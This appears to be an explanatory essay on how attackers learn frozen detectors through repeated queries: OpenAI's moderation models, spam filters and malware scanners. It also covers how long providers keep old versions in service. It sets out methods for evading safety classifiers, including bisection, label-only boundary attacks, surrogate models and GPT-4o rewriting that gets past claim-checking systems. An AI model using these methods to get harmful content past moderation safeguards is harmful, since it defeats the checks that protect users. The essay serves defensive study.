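# Attacker adaptation to frozen detector versions, and how long to keep old versions in service

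## Frozen detector versions and the time they are exposed

A detector is a program that labels an input as unwanted or acceptable. Antivirus products run detectors on files, companies that offer language models run them on requests and answers, and schools run them on essays to look for machine-written text. A company that provides a detector as an online service often gives each release its own name, stops changing it, and keeps it available for months after a better one has come out. This keeps customers' software working as it did when they tested it, but it also means that what attackers learn about getting unwanted material past a release stays true for as long as that release is available.

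OpenAI's text-moderation models are a good running example because the dates are public. Developers sent text to the models through a free service and received a judgement on whether it contained hate, harassment, violence or similar content.

### What a detector computes

Most detectors give the input a score, which is higher the more the input resembles unwanted material, and then flag it if the score reaches a threshold. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models says that they return a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one flag for the whole input. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a sample output. A one-line threat to kill people scored 0.99 for violence and 0.63 for threatening harassment, and the detector flagged both categories. The threat scored 0.30 for plain harassment,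 which the detector did not flag.

The customer decides how to act on the detector's output. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes platforms that delete a flagged post, hold it for a human moderator, or stop recommending it. A customer can also ignore the provider's flag and apply its own threshold to the score.

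Wherever the threshold sits, the detector makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of unwanted inputs that it passes. Hartmann and colleagues measured both for OpenAI's service on Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments by human writers, half of them toxic in the sample used. The rates were 17.1% and 25.6%. For 1,000 comments of each kind, that means:

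| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable comments | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |
| Toxic comments | 744 | 256 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold flags more acceptable comments as well as more toxic ones, so a provider cannot simply lower it whenever attackers learn to score below it. False flags are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because toxic comments are rare on most sites. If one comment in a hundred is toxic, then at the same rates, a detector checking 10,000 comments catches 74 toxic ones, misses 26, and wrongly flags about 1,690 acceptable ones.

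Attackers care about the lower row of the table. An evasion is a change to unwanted material that makes the detector pass it while it still serves the attacker's purpose. The people who wrote the 256 missed comments were not trying to get past OpenAI's detector, so those misses are not evasions. A low miss rate on such comments does not indicate how often a determined attacker with time to experiment would succeed.

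### Version names, aliases and dates

A frozen version is a release whose rules, weights (the numbers a trained model has learned) and threshold no longer change. OpenAI calls these releases snapshots and, on its page for *text-moderation-stable*, describes them as a way to lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Pinning is a customer's choice to keep calling one named version instead of the newest. The alternative is to call an alias, a name the provider can redirect from one version to the next.

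Customers pin a model version because a new one can score the same text differently. A developer on OpenAI's forum ran one text through the old moderation model and its successor. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, and the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. After the switch, a site that blocked posts at 0.5 for harassment would have started blocking this text, and a site that blocked at 0.4 for graphic violence would have stopped. Researchers also benefit from knowing which version they are calling. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors and could not establish whether Google had changed the model behind its Perspective service since the original experiments.

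OpenAI released text-moderation-007 on 25 January 2024. In *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), OpenAI described it as the company's most robust moderation model to date and pointed the aliases text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable to it. Eight months later, OpenAI announced its successor, omni-moderation, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The last two dates are listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

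| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2024 | Release of text-moderation-007 | 0 |
| 26 September 2024 | Release of omni-moderation | 245 |
| 28 April 2025 | Announcement of retirement | 459 |
| 27 October 2025 | Shutdown | 641 |

The deprecation window is the time between the announcement that a version will be retired and its shutdown, which was 182 days in this case. The service life is the time from release to shutdown, which was 641 days. The window was 28% of the service life. If OpenAI had given three months' notice instead of six, the frozen version would still have been available for 550 days.

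Attackers can begin work on the day of release, so a provider that considers only the length of its notice period is looking at just the last part of the exposure. The notice period differs from the earlier exposure because customers usually have a better model to switch to by then. In this case they had one well before the notice period began. The old and new models ran side by side for 396 days, and for the first 214 of those days OpenAI had announced no retirement date for the old one.

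Some customers were in effect pinned to an old model without having chosen it, and using an alias did not necessarily prevent this. OpenAI launched the successor under a new alias, omni-moderation-latest, so the old "latest" alias pointed only to the latest model in a discontinued line. The developer on the forum also noticed that a call naming no model returned the same scores as text-moderation-stable, although the documentation then gave omni-moderation as the default.

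The successor has now been in service longer than its predecessor was. OpenAI's page for *omni-moderation* lists only the September 2024 snapshot behind the alias. The company's *Changelog* records no newer general moderation model up to 24 November 2026, when that snapshot had been in service for 789 days. The snapshot is not on OpenAI's current list of planned retirements.

### Why a frozen detector gets worse

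A frozen program always gives the same answers to the same inputs. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests in March and April 2024, repeated them in June and July, and got consistent results. (Given the dates, the OpenAI model they tested was almost certainly text-moderation-007.) So if a frozen detector catches less this year than last, something outside it has changed: the material it checks, how attackers behave, or what they know about its inner workings.

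Drift is a change over time in the material a detector sees, whether or not anyone is trying to evade it. Slang changes, new topics come up, and people write with new tools. Hartmann and colleagues did not measure drift, but their results show how much a detector's miss rate depends on the material. OpenAI's detector missed about 9% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, a collection of short, explicit posts, and 53% of those in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where posts express hostility through stereotypes and insinuation. If a forum's users shifted from open to coded abuse, the detector's miss rate could rise steeply even if no one was trying to evade it.

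To correct ordinary drift, the provider collects recent examples, labels them, retrains the detector on them, and measures its error rates again on recent material. The last step is easy to neglect. For example, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) gives accuracy figures only from tests done when the model was released.

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular detector it faces. It also changes the incoming material, and Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call this change adversarial drift. They say it differs from ordinary drift in three ways. First, only the unwanted material changes. Second, the change depends on which detector is deployed, because the attacker studies that detector first. Third, the change always works against the detector, whereas ordinary drift may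 not affect its accuracy. Because only the unwanted material changes, acceptable inputs score just as they did before, so a customer who watches only for complaints about wrongly blocked posts will notice nothing.

Sethi and Kantardzic criticise most methods for handling drift because those methods treat it as a harmless change that an update will fix. If the attacker can study the updated detector as easily as the old one, retraining on last month's evasions helps only until the attacker finds new ones. Sethi and Kantardzic also describe a worse case, taken from earlier work by Kantchelian and colleagues. An attacker who knows enough about the training data may imitate acceptable inputs so closely that malicious and acceptable inputs overlap on every feature the detector measures. Retraining on those features cannot then separate them, and the provider has to find new features to measure.

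A defense against an adaptive attack therefore has to limit what the attacker learns as well as change the model. A provider can restrict how often people test the detector, watch for people who are probing it, and replace the version before attackers learn too much about it. Sethi and Kantardzic designed their system for early warning and recovery, and in simulated attacks it detected the change with human labels for fewer than 6% of inputs on average. This result is encouraging but limited, because the simulated attackers followed a script they had written.

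The third way a frozen detector loses its value is disclosure, when someone publishes or leaks its weights or rules, or extracts them from software that runs on the customer's machine. Hartmann and colleagues say that outsiders to a commercial service ordinarily have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or the algorithm. The provider can count and cap those inputs. For example, OpenAI's page for omni-moderation lists a cap of 5,000 requests a day for a free account, which still allows 910,000 tests over a 182-day window. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can test it without a cap, and the provider has no record of the tests.

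Caps and monitoring are useless against someone who has the copy, and shutting the version down does not take the copy back. The remaining option is to move customers quickly from the disclosed version to a replacement different enough that an attacker can learn little about it from the copy. Lightly retraining the same weights may not make it different enough.

The distinction between an adaptive attack and disclosure can become less clear over time. *HateBench* (2025), the study by Shen and colleagues that Becker and colleagues repeated, includes a scenario in which the attacker uses a detector's outputs to build a surrogate, an imitation of the detector, and then refines hateful text against it. The attacker never obtains the real weights but ends up with a private substitute for them. Keeping a version frozen for longer gives attackers more time to build a surrogate, which does not go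 out of date while that version is in service.

### Who bears the risk of an old version

The harm from an outdated version depends on who gets to choose it. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers get 40% of their attempts past the old version and 10% past the new one, and 5% of all traffic still goes to the old one.

In the mildest case, a customer such as a forum pins the old version, and the attackers are its own users, who cannot choose which version checks their posts. The forum lets through 40% of attempts, all other customers let through 10%, and the average over all traffic is 11.5%. The harm stays within the forum and falls on the people who use it, who were not consulted about pinning. The forum can end it by moving to the new version. Public access makes the forum's position worse, because an attacker can open an account, call the same version, and practise on an exact copy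 of the forum's detector, except for any threshold the forum has set itself.

The situation is very different when the attacker can choose the version. A company might attach a safety detector to each release of its language model and let callers pick any release still in service. The detector is then meant to stop the callers themselves, and an attacker will pick the release with the weakest detector. Every attacker has a 40% success rate, however little legitimate traffic the old version carries, and the improvement in the new version protects nobody until the old one is withdrawn. Falling usage therefore doesn't make an old version harmless, though providers naturally take it as a sign that it has become so. OpenAI's text-moderation service mostly avoided this problem because the developer chose the version, rather than the author of the text.

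In the remaining case, attackers use the old version for practice. Every customer has moved to the new detector, but the old one still accepts queries. An attacker collects evasions that work on the old version and then tries them on the new one. If 100 evasions work on the old detector and 30 of them also work on the new one, the attacker starts with 30 working evasions before sending the new detector a single test. An evasion that works on both is said to transfer, and the risk in this case depends entirely on how often that happens.

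How useful an old version is for practising attacks also depends on whether the new version is harder to practise on. For the 396 days in which OpenAI ran both moderation models, both were free to developers and returned scores, so an attacker who wanted to beat omni-moderation had little reason to practise on the older text-moderation. An old version is more useful to attackers when the provider restricts the new one more tightly, by hiding its scores, capping its use or vetting its customers. Becker and colleagues found omni-moderation only slightly more robust than text-moderation against adversarial hate campaigns. That is a reason to doubt that a new release makes old attack methods obsolete, but it does not show how many individual evasions still work on the new version.

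## How repeated queries reveal a fixed decision rule

A detector's threshold sets a boundary between the inputs it flags and those it passes. An attacker who knows where the boundary is knows how much to change an unwanted input to get it through. Providers do not publish this boundary, but an attacker can narrow down its location with each result the detector returns.

### Finding one point on the boundary

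Suppose an attacker has one input that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can make mixtures of the two. The attacker has label-only access, so they see whether the detector flagged an input but never the score. They can search efficiently for the boundary by bisection, which halves the remaining range with each query. The attacker first submits the halfway mixture. If the detector flags it, the boundary lies between that mixture and the passed input. If the detector passes it, the boundary lies between that mixture and the flagged input.

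After k answers, the remaining stretch is 1/2^k of the original distance. Ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024 of that distance, and 20 answers shrink it to about a millionth. An attacker therefore needs few queries to locate the boundary precisely. Even if their query budget (the number of tests they can run) drops from 20 to ten, they can still locate it to within a tenth of a percent of the original distance.

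Bisection works only if the detector gives the same input the same answer throughout the search, as a frozen version does. It also requires inputs that can be blended in small steps. A computer can blend two photographs by averaging their pixels, but it can't do this with the words in two emails, because each word is either present or absent. Bisection also finds only one crossing point, while the attacker wants the one that requires the least change to their original input.

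### Learning enough to evade cheaply

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized the attacker's search for the best input that a detector will pass. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch, and a cost function that measures how much worse any other input would be. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among all inputs the detector passes. The attacker starts with one flagged and one passed input and may submit any others to the detector.

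Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors learnable if some method always finds an input of minimal cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the detector and the two starting inputs. The number can grow like a square or a cube, for example, but can't double with each added feature. A looser version accepts any input whose cost is within a factor k of the minimum. Neither version requires the attacker to reconstruct the whole detector.

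The main positive result concerns linear detectors, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight, add up the results, and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold:

flag if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

If the features vary continuously and the attacker's penalty for changing them is a weighted sum of the changes, an attacker can get as close to the minimum penalty as they like with a polynomial number of queries. Changing feature i by one unit moves the score by |wᵢ| and adds aᵢ to the penalty, so the evasion with the lowest penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio of |wᵢ| to aᵢ. To find that feature, the attacker needs only the relative sizes of the weights. The attacker can measure these by bisection, because from a point near the boundary, a feature with twice the weight has to move half as far to change the answer.

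Take a linear detector with 1,000 features and allow about 20 queries for each. The total is 20,000 queries, which takes 200 days at 100 queries a day and two days at 10,000 a day. At the slower rate, an attacker who began when OpenAI announced the retirement of its old moderation model would have run out of time before the shutdown 182 days later, while one who began on the day of release would have finished 441 days before the shutdown. (OpenAI's model was not a simple linear detector, so these figures only give a sense of scale.)

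Many features are yes-or-no, such as whether an email contains a given word. For linear detectors with such features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can affect the outcome is NP-complete, which is strong evidence that no method can do this quickly in every case. But if every change counts equally, an attacker can still find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning most of the weights.

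Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear spam filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, two standard ways of setting the weights. The simulated spammer did not know the filters' roughly 290,000 features and could add or remove only words from a list. The table gives medians over the runs that got started.

| Word list | Queries, naive Bayes | Words changed | Queries, maximum entropy | Words changed |
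|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 23 | 119,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 34 | 10,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 31 | 9,000 | 12 |

The evasions were close to optimal for the words available. At least half exceeded the minimum number of words by no more than 17%, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse evasion can use far fewer queries. Against the maximum entropy filter, switching from the dictionary to the list of common words cut the number of queries by more than 90% and required two extra words.

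The attack failed in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy because the spammer never found a single word that changed the classification. Lowd and Meek thought that starting from another pair of emails would probably fix this. The slowest run took about 6.5 million queries, but they had designed their method to be easy to analyse and said that someone who knew the domain could use far fewer.

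### Beyond linear detectors

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the result to a larger family, the convex-inducing classifiers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it flags or the inputs it passes form a convex set. Linear detectors qualify, and so does an anomaly detector that passes everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

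Suppose the flagged set is convex and the attacker's cost is again a weighted sum of changes. The attacker picks a cost C and tests the inputs that reach it by changing a single feature, either up or down. With 1,000 features, there are 2,000 such inputs. If the detector flags all of them, convexity guarantees that it also flags every other input with cost C or less, so the minimum evasion cost is above C. If it passes any of them, the attacker has an evasion at cost C. Either result narrows the range that contains the minimum, and the attacker repeats the process with new values of C until the range is small enough.

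The attacker never maps the boundary. For convex sets in general, mapping it can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Skipping that step saves queries even against linear detectors. With 1,000 directions to search and 20 rounds of halving, the best method in the paper needs about 10,000 queries in the worst case, half as many as searching each direction separately. Nelson and colleagues also proved that when the flagged set is convex, no method can guarantee a near-minimal evasion with fewer queries than there are features, so this attacker needs at least 1,000.

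Some combinations of detector and distance measure make small evasions hard to find. If the flagged set is convex and the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance, guaranteeing an evasion within twice the minimum distance can take more than 10^62 queries for 1,000 features. This protection depends on the attacker needing a change that small. An attacker who accepts about 32 times the minimum distance can go back to the 2,000 single-feature changes. Whether such a large change would ruin the input for the attacker's purpose depends on the input.

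All these results assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can submit any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to send actual emails or files, and that it is generally difficult to find an email with a given set of feature values. Most current detectors are also neural networks, which need not be convex-inducing, and the evidence for those comes from experiments.

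### Weights, scores and labels

An attacker who has a detector's weights can compute its gradient without querying it. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the score fastest. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time and measuring how the score changes. In the linear example, this takes one query for the starting input and one for each feature, if the detector returns exact scores.

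| Access | Queries to learn 1,000 weights | At 100 a day | At 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 | 0 days | 0 days |
| Scores | 1,001 | 10 days | 0.1 days |
| Labels only | 20,000 | 200 days | 2 days |

Hiding the scores makes this attacker's job 20 times longer, which matters a lot at 100 queries a day and very little at 10,000.

The gap was at first much wider for neural networks. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and described it as the first effective label-only attack on networks that classify natural photographs. It starts with an image that the network already gets wrong and gradually moves it closer to the original photograph while keeping the answer wrong. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it used an average of 1.2 million predictions per image. DeepFool, an attack that uses gradients, needed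 about seven predictions and 37 gradient computations. The changes to the images ended up about equally small, so label-only access greatly increased the number of queries without making the attack less successful. The Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries if the attacker only wanted a change too small to see.

Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. It worked on the examples they published, but they gave no overall success rate. Most of the images needed much larger changes than in the laboratory tests, and some had slightly visible noise.

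Attackers soon needed fewer queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimated the gradient's direction from the labels of many slightly altered images near the boundary. On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its altered images were closer to the originals after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack's were after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, it needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match attacks that had full access to the network. *ADBA* (2024) improved on four earlier label-only attacks across six image models.

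HopSkipJump appeared about 16 months after the Boundary Attack, a shorter period than OpenAI's old moderation model spent in service. If a provider had frozen an image classifier in late 2017 after calculating that a label-only attack would need a million queries, that estimate would have been far too high within a year and a half, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

These attacks have an advantage over attacks on text or software because nobody notices tiny changes to thousands of pixels. An altered program must still run, and an altered sentence must still say what the attacker wants.

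### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker can use the detector's answers as labels to train a surrogate model, then search for evasions on the surrogate instead of the real detector. Evasions that work on the surrogate often work on the real detector too, because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

It is hard to say in general how often attacks made on a surrogate model also fool the target. Brendel and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks made on several surrogates at once succeeded against the target up to 100% of the time in some settings. They also report that training a model on attacks made against other models was a very successful defence in a 2017 competition. They regarded surrogates as cumbersome because a good one needs training data similar to the target's. An attacker might collect that data through queries, but in 2017 nobody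 had shown that this would work for varied natural images.

For a provider, the main difference is when the queries arrive. An attacker sends many queries at the start to train a surrogate, then only one or two per evasion to check that it transfers to the real detector. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker may look like an ordinary customer.

### Ten tries per claim

Attackers can also save queries by using recent language models. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested four systems that look up evidence to judge whether political claims are true. The attacker saw only the verdict and could submit at most ten rewordings of each claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o reworded the claims, and automatic checks rejected any version that changed the meaning or read badly. In one condition, the rewriter's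 instructions stayed the same for all ten tries. In another, a second copy of the model revised the instructions after each failure, based on all the earlier attempts.

| System | Success, fixed instructions | Success, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (commercial search model) | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL (research system) | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact (research system) | 35.9% | 40.3% |
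| ClaimBuster (older, keyword-based system) | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The percentages appear to be shares of the claims that each system had judged correctly before the rewording. Most of the errors counted were false claims that the system then accepted as true, but the study also counted true claims that it then rejected.

Ten labels cannot reveal much about a neural network's boundary, but the table suggests that the attacker did not need to know much about it. Learning from the answers added between 4 and 10 percentage points to the success rate on the three modern systems. Most of the success came from a language model that could already produce good rewordings and stopped when one worked. Evasion can therefore take fewer queries than the totals in the earlier examples. Those totals apply to an attacker who wants a guaranteed way to evade detection with only small changes to any input, whereas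 this attacker accepted failure on most claims.

The attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim. Each success against the modern systems cost between $0.75 and $2.50, so the discovery rate, or number of working evasions found per unit of effort, was between 0.4 and 1.3 per dollar. Limiting the attacker to four tries per claim would still have allowed 60 to 75% of the successes.

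Bethany and colleagues ran the experiment once, on one collection of claims, and no human checked whether the successful rewordings kept their meaning. Some may not have, which would make the true success rates lower. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. They also compared their attack with four older methods that swap words or characters, none of which succeeded on more than 3.9% of claims against the modern systems. Those methods need scores, so they had to work on a surrogate, and because it was trained on a separate collection of claims rather than on the target's answers, their poor results are weak evidence against surrogates in general.

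### What freezing adds

In the linear example, an attacker making 100 queries a day has to combine an answer from the first day with one from the 200th. This is possible only if both describe the same detector. Nelson and colleagues state the assumption openly: the attacker faces a fixed classifier that does not adapt during the search. If a provider instead switched to an unrelated detector every 30 days, the attacker would have 3,000 answers at each switch, enough for 150 of the 1,000 weights, and would then have to start again. (A real replacement usually resembles its predecessor, so some of the knowledge may carry over.)

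Freezing also lets attackers pool what they learn. Fifty people making 100 queries a day each can collect the 20,000 answers in four days, and they only need to share a list. Setting its own threshold gives a customer only limited protection. In a linear detector, a different threshold moves the boundary but doesn't change the weights. An attacker who has the shared weights therefore needs about 20 more queries to find a customer's threshold, if that customer's site shows whether it blocked a post.

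Attackers also have more reason to make a large initial effort when the results last. Suppose that a fresh search takes 1,000 queries for each unwanted input, while an attacker who already knows the weights needs one query to confirm each evasion. Using 20,000 queries to recover the weights then saves queries overall after about 20 inputs. An attacker who expects the version to be withdrawn next week may not bother, but if the provider's website lists a shutdown date six months away, the attacker knows how long the weights will be useful.

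An attacker who has learned a version's decision rule can exploit it until the provider retires that version. To prevent this in the linear example, the provider would have to retire each version within 200 days if attackers can make 100 queries a day, and within two days if they can make 10,000. No provider with paying customers could replace versions every two days, so frequent replacement is a plausible defence only when something else limits how fast attackers can query.

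The ten-try attack takes about a minute, so it works as well on a version's first day in service as on its last, and no realistic replacement schedule would interrupt it. Keeping a version in service longer does, however, give attackers more time to reuse and share the evasions they have found.

### Whether real attackers do this

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that research of this kind has little to do with how criminals behave. The team, which included people from Meta and the security company Norton, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or the finely tuned inputs described in the research literature. They also looked at phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training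 data. They examined a small set of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also say that nobody has identified a real attacker using gradients, but both rely on Apruzzese and co-workers for this claim. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, provides separate supporting evidence and concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents.

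The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker who evades a detector has no reason to report it. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any that the detector confidently classified as legitimate. It was still a reasonable place to look for attacks that stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary, and the team found no sign of those. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "we cannot prove it (yet)".

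The bigger problem with the objection is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves provide the strongest example in their study of a 2021 contest, where teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm, but they still queried a fixed detector repeatedly until they beat it. At 100 queries a day, the winners would have needed four days. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study, also found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use.

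The objection is much stronger for detectors that attackers cannot query. *A No-Defense Defense* notes that outsiders cannot query network intrusion detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having four layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The system's response is also delayed, so a spammer may never learn which message triggered it. A public moderation service that returns a score for any text within seconds has none of these protections.

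Apruzzese and co-workers also argue that attacks mainly require skilled people's time, which query counts don't measure. The contest supports this, since the team with the fewest queries was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. In 2023 this was a good reason to expect attackers to keep using old methods. It is less convincing now that a general-purpose language model can do the rewording for under a dollar a claim, although the ten-query study shows only that such attacks are affordable, not that criminals have adopted them.

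## Malware detection from signatures to learned classifiers

Malware authors were testing their work against detectors long before anyone reworded a text to get it past a safety classifier. Some paid for the tests, and court and police records describe the services they used. Researchers have also measured how frozen malware detectors perform over several years, which few people have done for other kinds of detector.

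### Byte signatures

A signature is a pattern that an antivirus vendor takes from a known piece of malware. According to *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019), the vendor writes the signature after someone identifies the malware, and customers' machines then download the signature or look it up online. In the simplest case, the signature is a sequence of bytes from the malware file, and the detector flags any file that contains the same sequence.

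This kind of rule rarely causes false alarms. A byte has 256 possible values, so a given run of 16 bytes would appear at a given place in random data about once in 3 × 10^38 cases. Real programs share a lot of code, so the vendor has to pick a run that legitimate software doesn't contain. A match on a well-chosen signature is then close to proof that the file is malicious.

Changing one byte in the run is also enough to break the rule, and repacking changes nearly all the bytes in the file. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores it when the file is run, so a new encryption key changes the file's contents but not its behaviour. Polymorphic malware makes such changes automatically with each new copy, and it also varies the restoring routine so that the vendor can't use that as the signature. If a criminal sends a fresh copy to each of 10,000 victims,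 a signature taken from the first copy may catch none of the others.

Vendors responded by examining programs after they had unpacked themselves in memory, and by watching what programs do when they run. These methods are harder to evade, but the product on a customer's machine is still a fixed set of rules between updates, and a criminal can install the same product.

### How long vendors take to catch up

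Attackers build malware, scan it privately with the products their victims are likely to use, alter it if any product flags it, and release it when none does. A product that catches 95% of all malware may therefore catch none of a given attacker's on the day of release. The vendor can't start to respond until it receives a sample.

Researchers have difficulty measuring how long malware goes undetected, because a sample enters a study only after someone has found it. They can more easily measure how quickly vendors begin to detect samples already in a collection. *Detection and Analysis of Drive-by Downloads and Malicious Websites* (2020) reports an older experiment by Narvaez and colleagues, who gathered malware with a honeypot (a decoy computer that attracts attacks). They scanned it with five products, then again 30 days later. The last column below assumes that no product stopped detecting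 a file it had caught the first time.

| Product | Caught at first scan | Caught 30 days later | Share of first misses caught by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 91% | 98% | 78% |
| Norton | 66% | 90% | 71% |
| CA | 61% | 81% | 51% |
| ClamWin | 62% | 75% | 34% |
| Trend Micro | 69% | 70% | 3% |

Four of the five products missed about a third of the malware or more at the first scan, and a month later three of them still missed between 19% and 30%. *Detection and Analysis of Drive-by Downloads* attributes the low initial detection rates to polymorphism, although malware that was simply new would have produced the same result. The products have changed since then, so the table is better evidence of how much vendors differ than of how quickly any of them detects new malware now.

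Vendors of network detectors also use signatures. *Security* (2018), a study of the rules for the Snort network intrusion detector, compared the date each software vulnerability became public with the date a matching rule appeared. In a significant share of cases, the rule appeared at least two weeks later. By contrast, in one false alarm, the maintainers replied within two days and corrected the rule the same day.

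Antivirus vendors also seem more willing to miss malware than to block a legitimate program. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), Miller and colleagues found that vendors' verdicts on the same file tend to change from benign to malicious over time, and that they took about a year to settle.

Vendors also learn from one another. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes a project that rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for over a year. The researchers found five groups of products whose verdicts changed at about the same time, and concluded that vendors widely copy each other's labels. Showing a file to one vendor may therefore expose it to several, which gives malware authors a good reason to test in private.

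### Counter-antivirus services

VirusTotal, a legitimate online service, scans a file with dozens of antivirus products and shares it with the security industry. A counter-antivirus service offers the same scan and promises not to share the file.

The best documented of these services is Scan4You. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, it opened in 2009, let anyone sign up, and charged $0.15 for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans. The attacker who needed 20,000 label-only tests to learn a linear detector with 1,000 features would have used a fifth of one month's subscription. Trend Micro, itself an antivirus vendor, estimated that the service earned at most $15,000 a month in 2013, equal to 500 subscriptions, and perhaps two or three times as much later.

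The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* reports that Scan4You had at least thousands of users. One of them tested malware there and then used it to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built Scan4You's scanning into the malware toolkit, so buyers could test their files without visiting the website.

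A jury convicted one of the two operators, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years that September. The court put the losses at $20.5 billion. That figure shows that criminals with a lot of money at stake thought private testing was worth paying for, but not how much the testing contributed to the losses, since some of this malware would have evaded detection anyway.

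Scan4You kept its file scans private by running the antivirus products itself, with their reporting to the vendors switched off, but it was less careful with web addresses. Customers also wanted to know whether security products had blacklisted the sites from which they planned to spread or control their malware, and Scan4You could only find out by querying the vendors' servers. Trend Micro saw these queries from 2012 onwards. Malware authors typically checked an address just before starting a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block new malicious domains before anyone used them. Two rival services, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, made the same mistake. Vendors could therefore see customers' tests against a hosted service but not their tests against installed software.

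Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after its operators were arrested. Trend Micro expected the customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the largest remaining rival it knew of, but saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of them had stopped using public services of this kind. They may instead have gone somewhere Trend Micro wasn't watching. *European police target anti-malware detection services and their customers* (Paganini, 2017) reports that in June 2017 police in six European countries targeted customers of another counter-antivirus service and a related tool, arresting six people and interviewing 36.

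American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down the next large service, AVCheck, on 27 May 2025. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The police replaced its login page with a fake one that warned users off. They also took its database, which linked users to known ransomware groups, according to Arghire's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement*. Red Hot Cyber reports that in January 2026 Dutch police arrested a man at Schiphol Airport whom they suspect of running AVCheck.

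AVCheck had sister sites that sold crypting, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. Customers could thus buy both malware testing and crypting from the same group. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, drawing on the court filings, gives prices of $15 to $1,000 for crypting services in general. It also reports that the FBI had linked one of the sister sites, Cryptor.biz, to at least 37 other investigations. Criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, so some were probably already open to Scan4You's customers in 2017.

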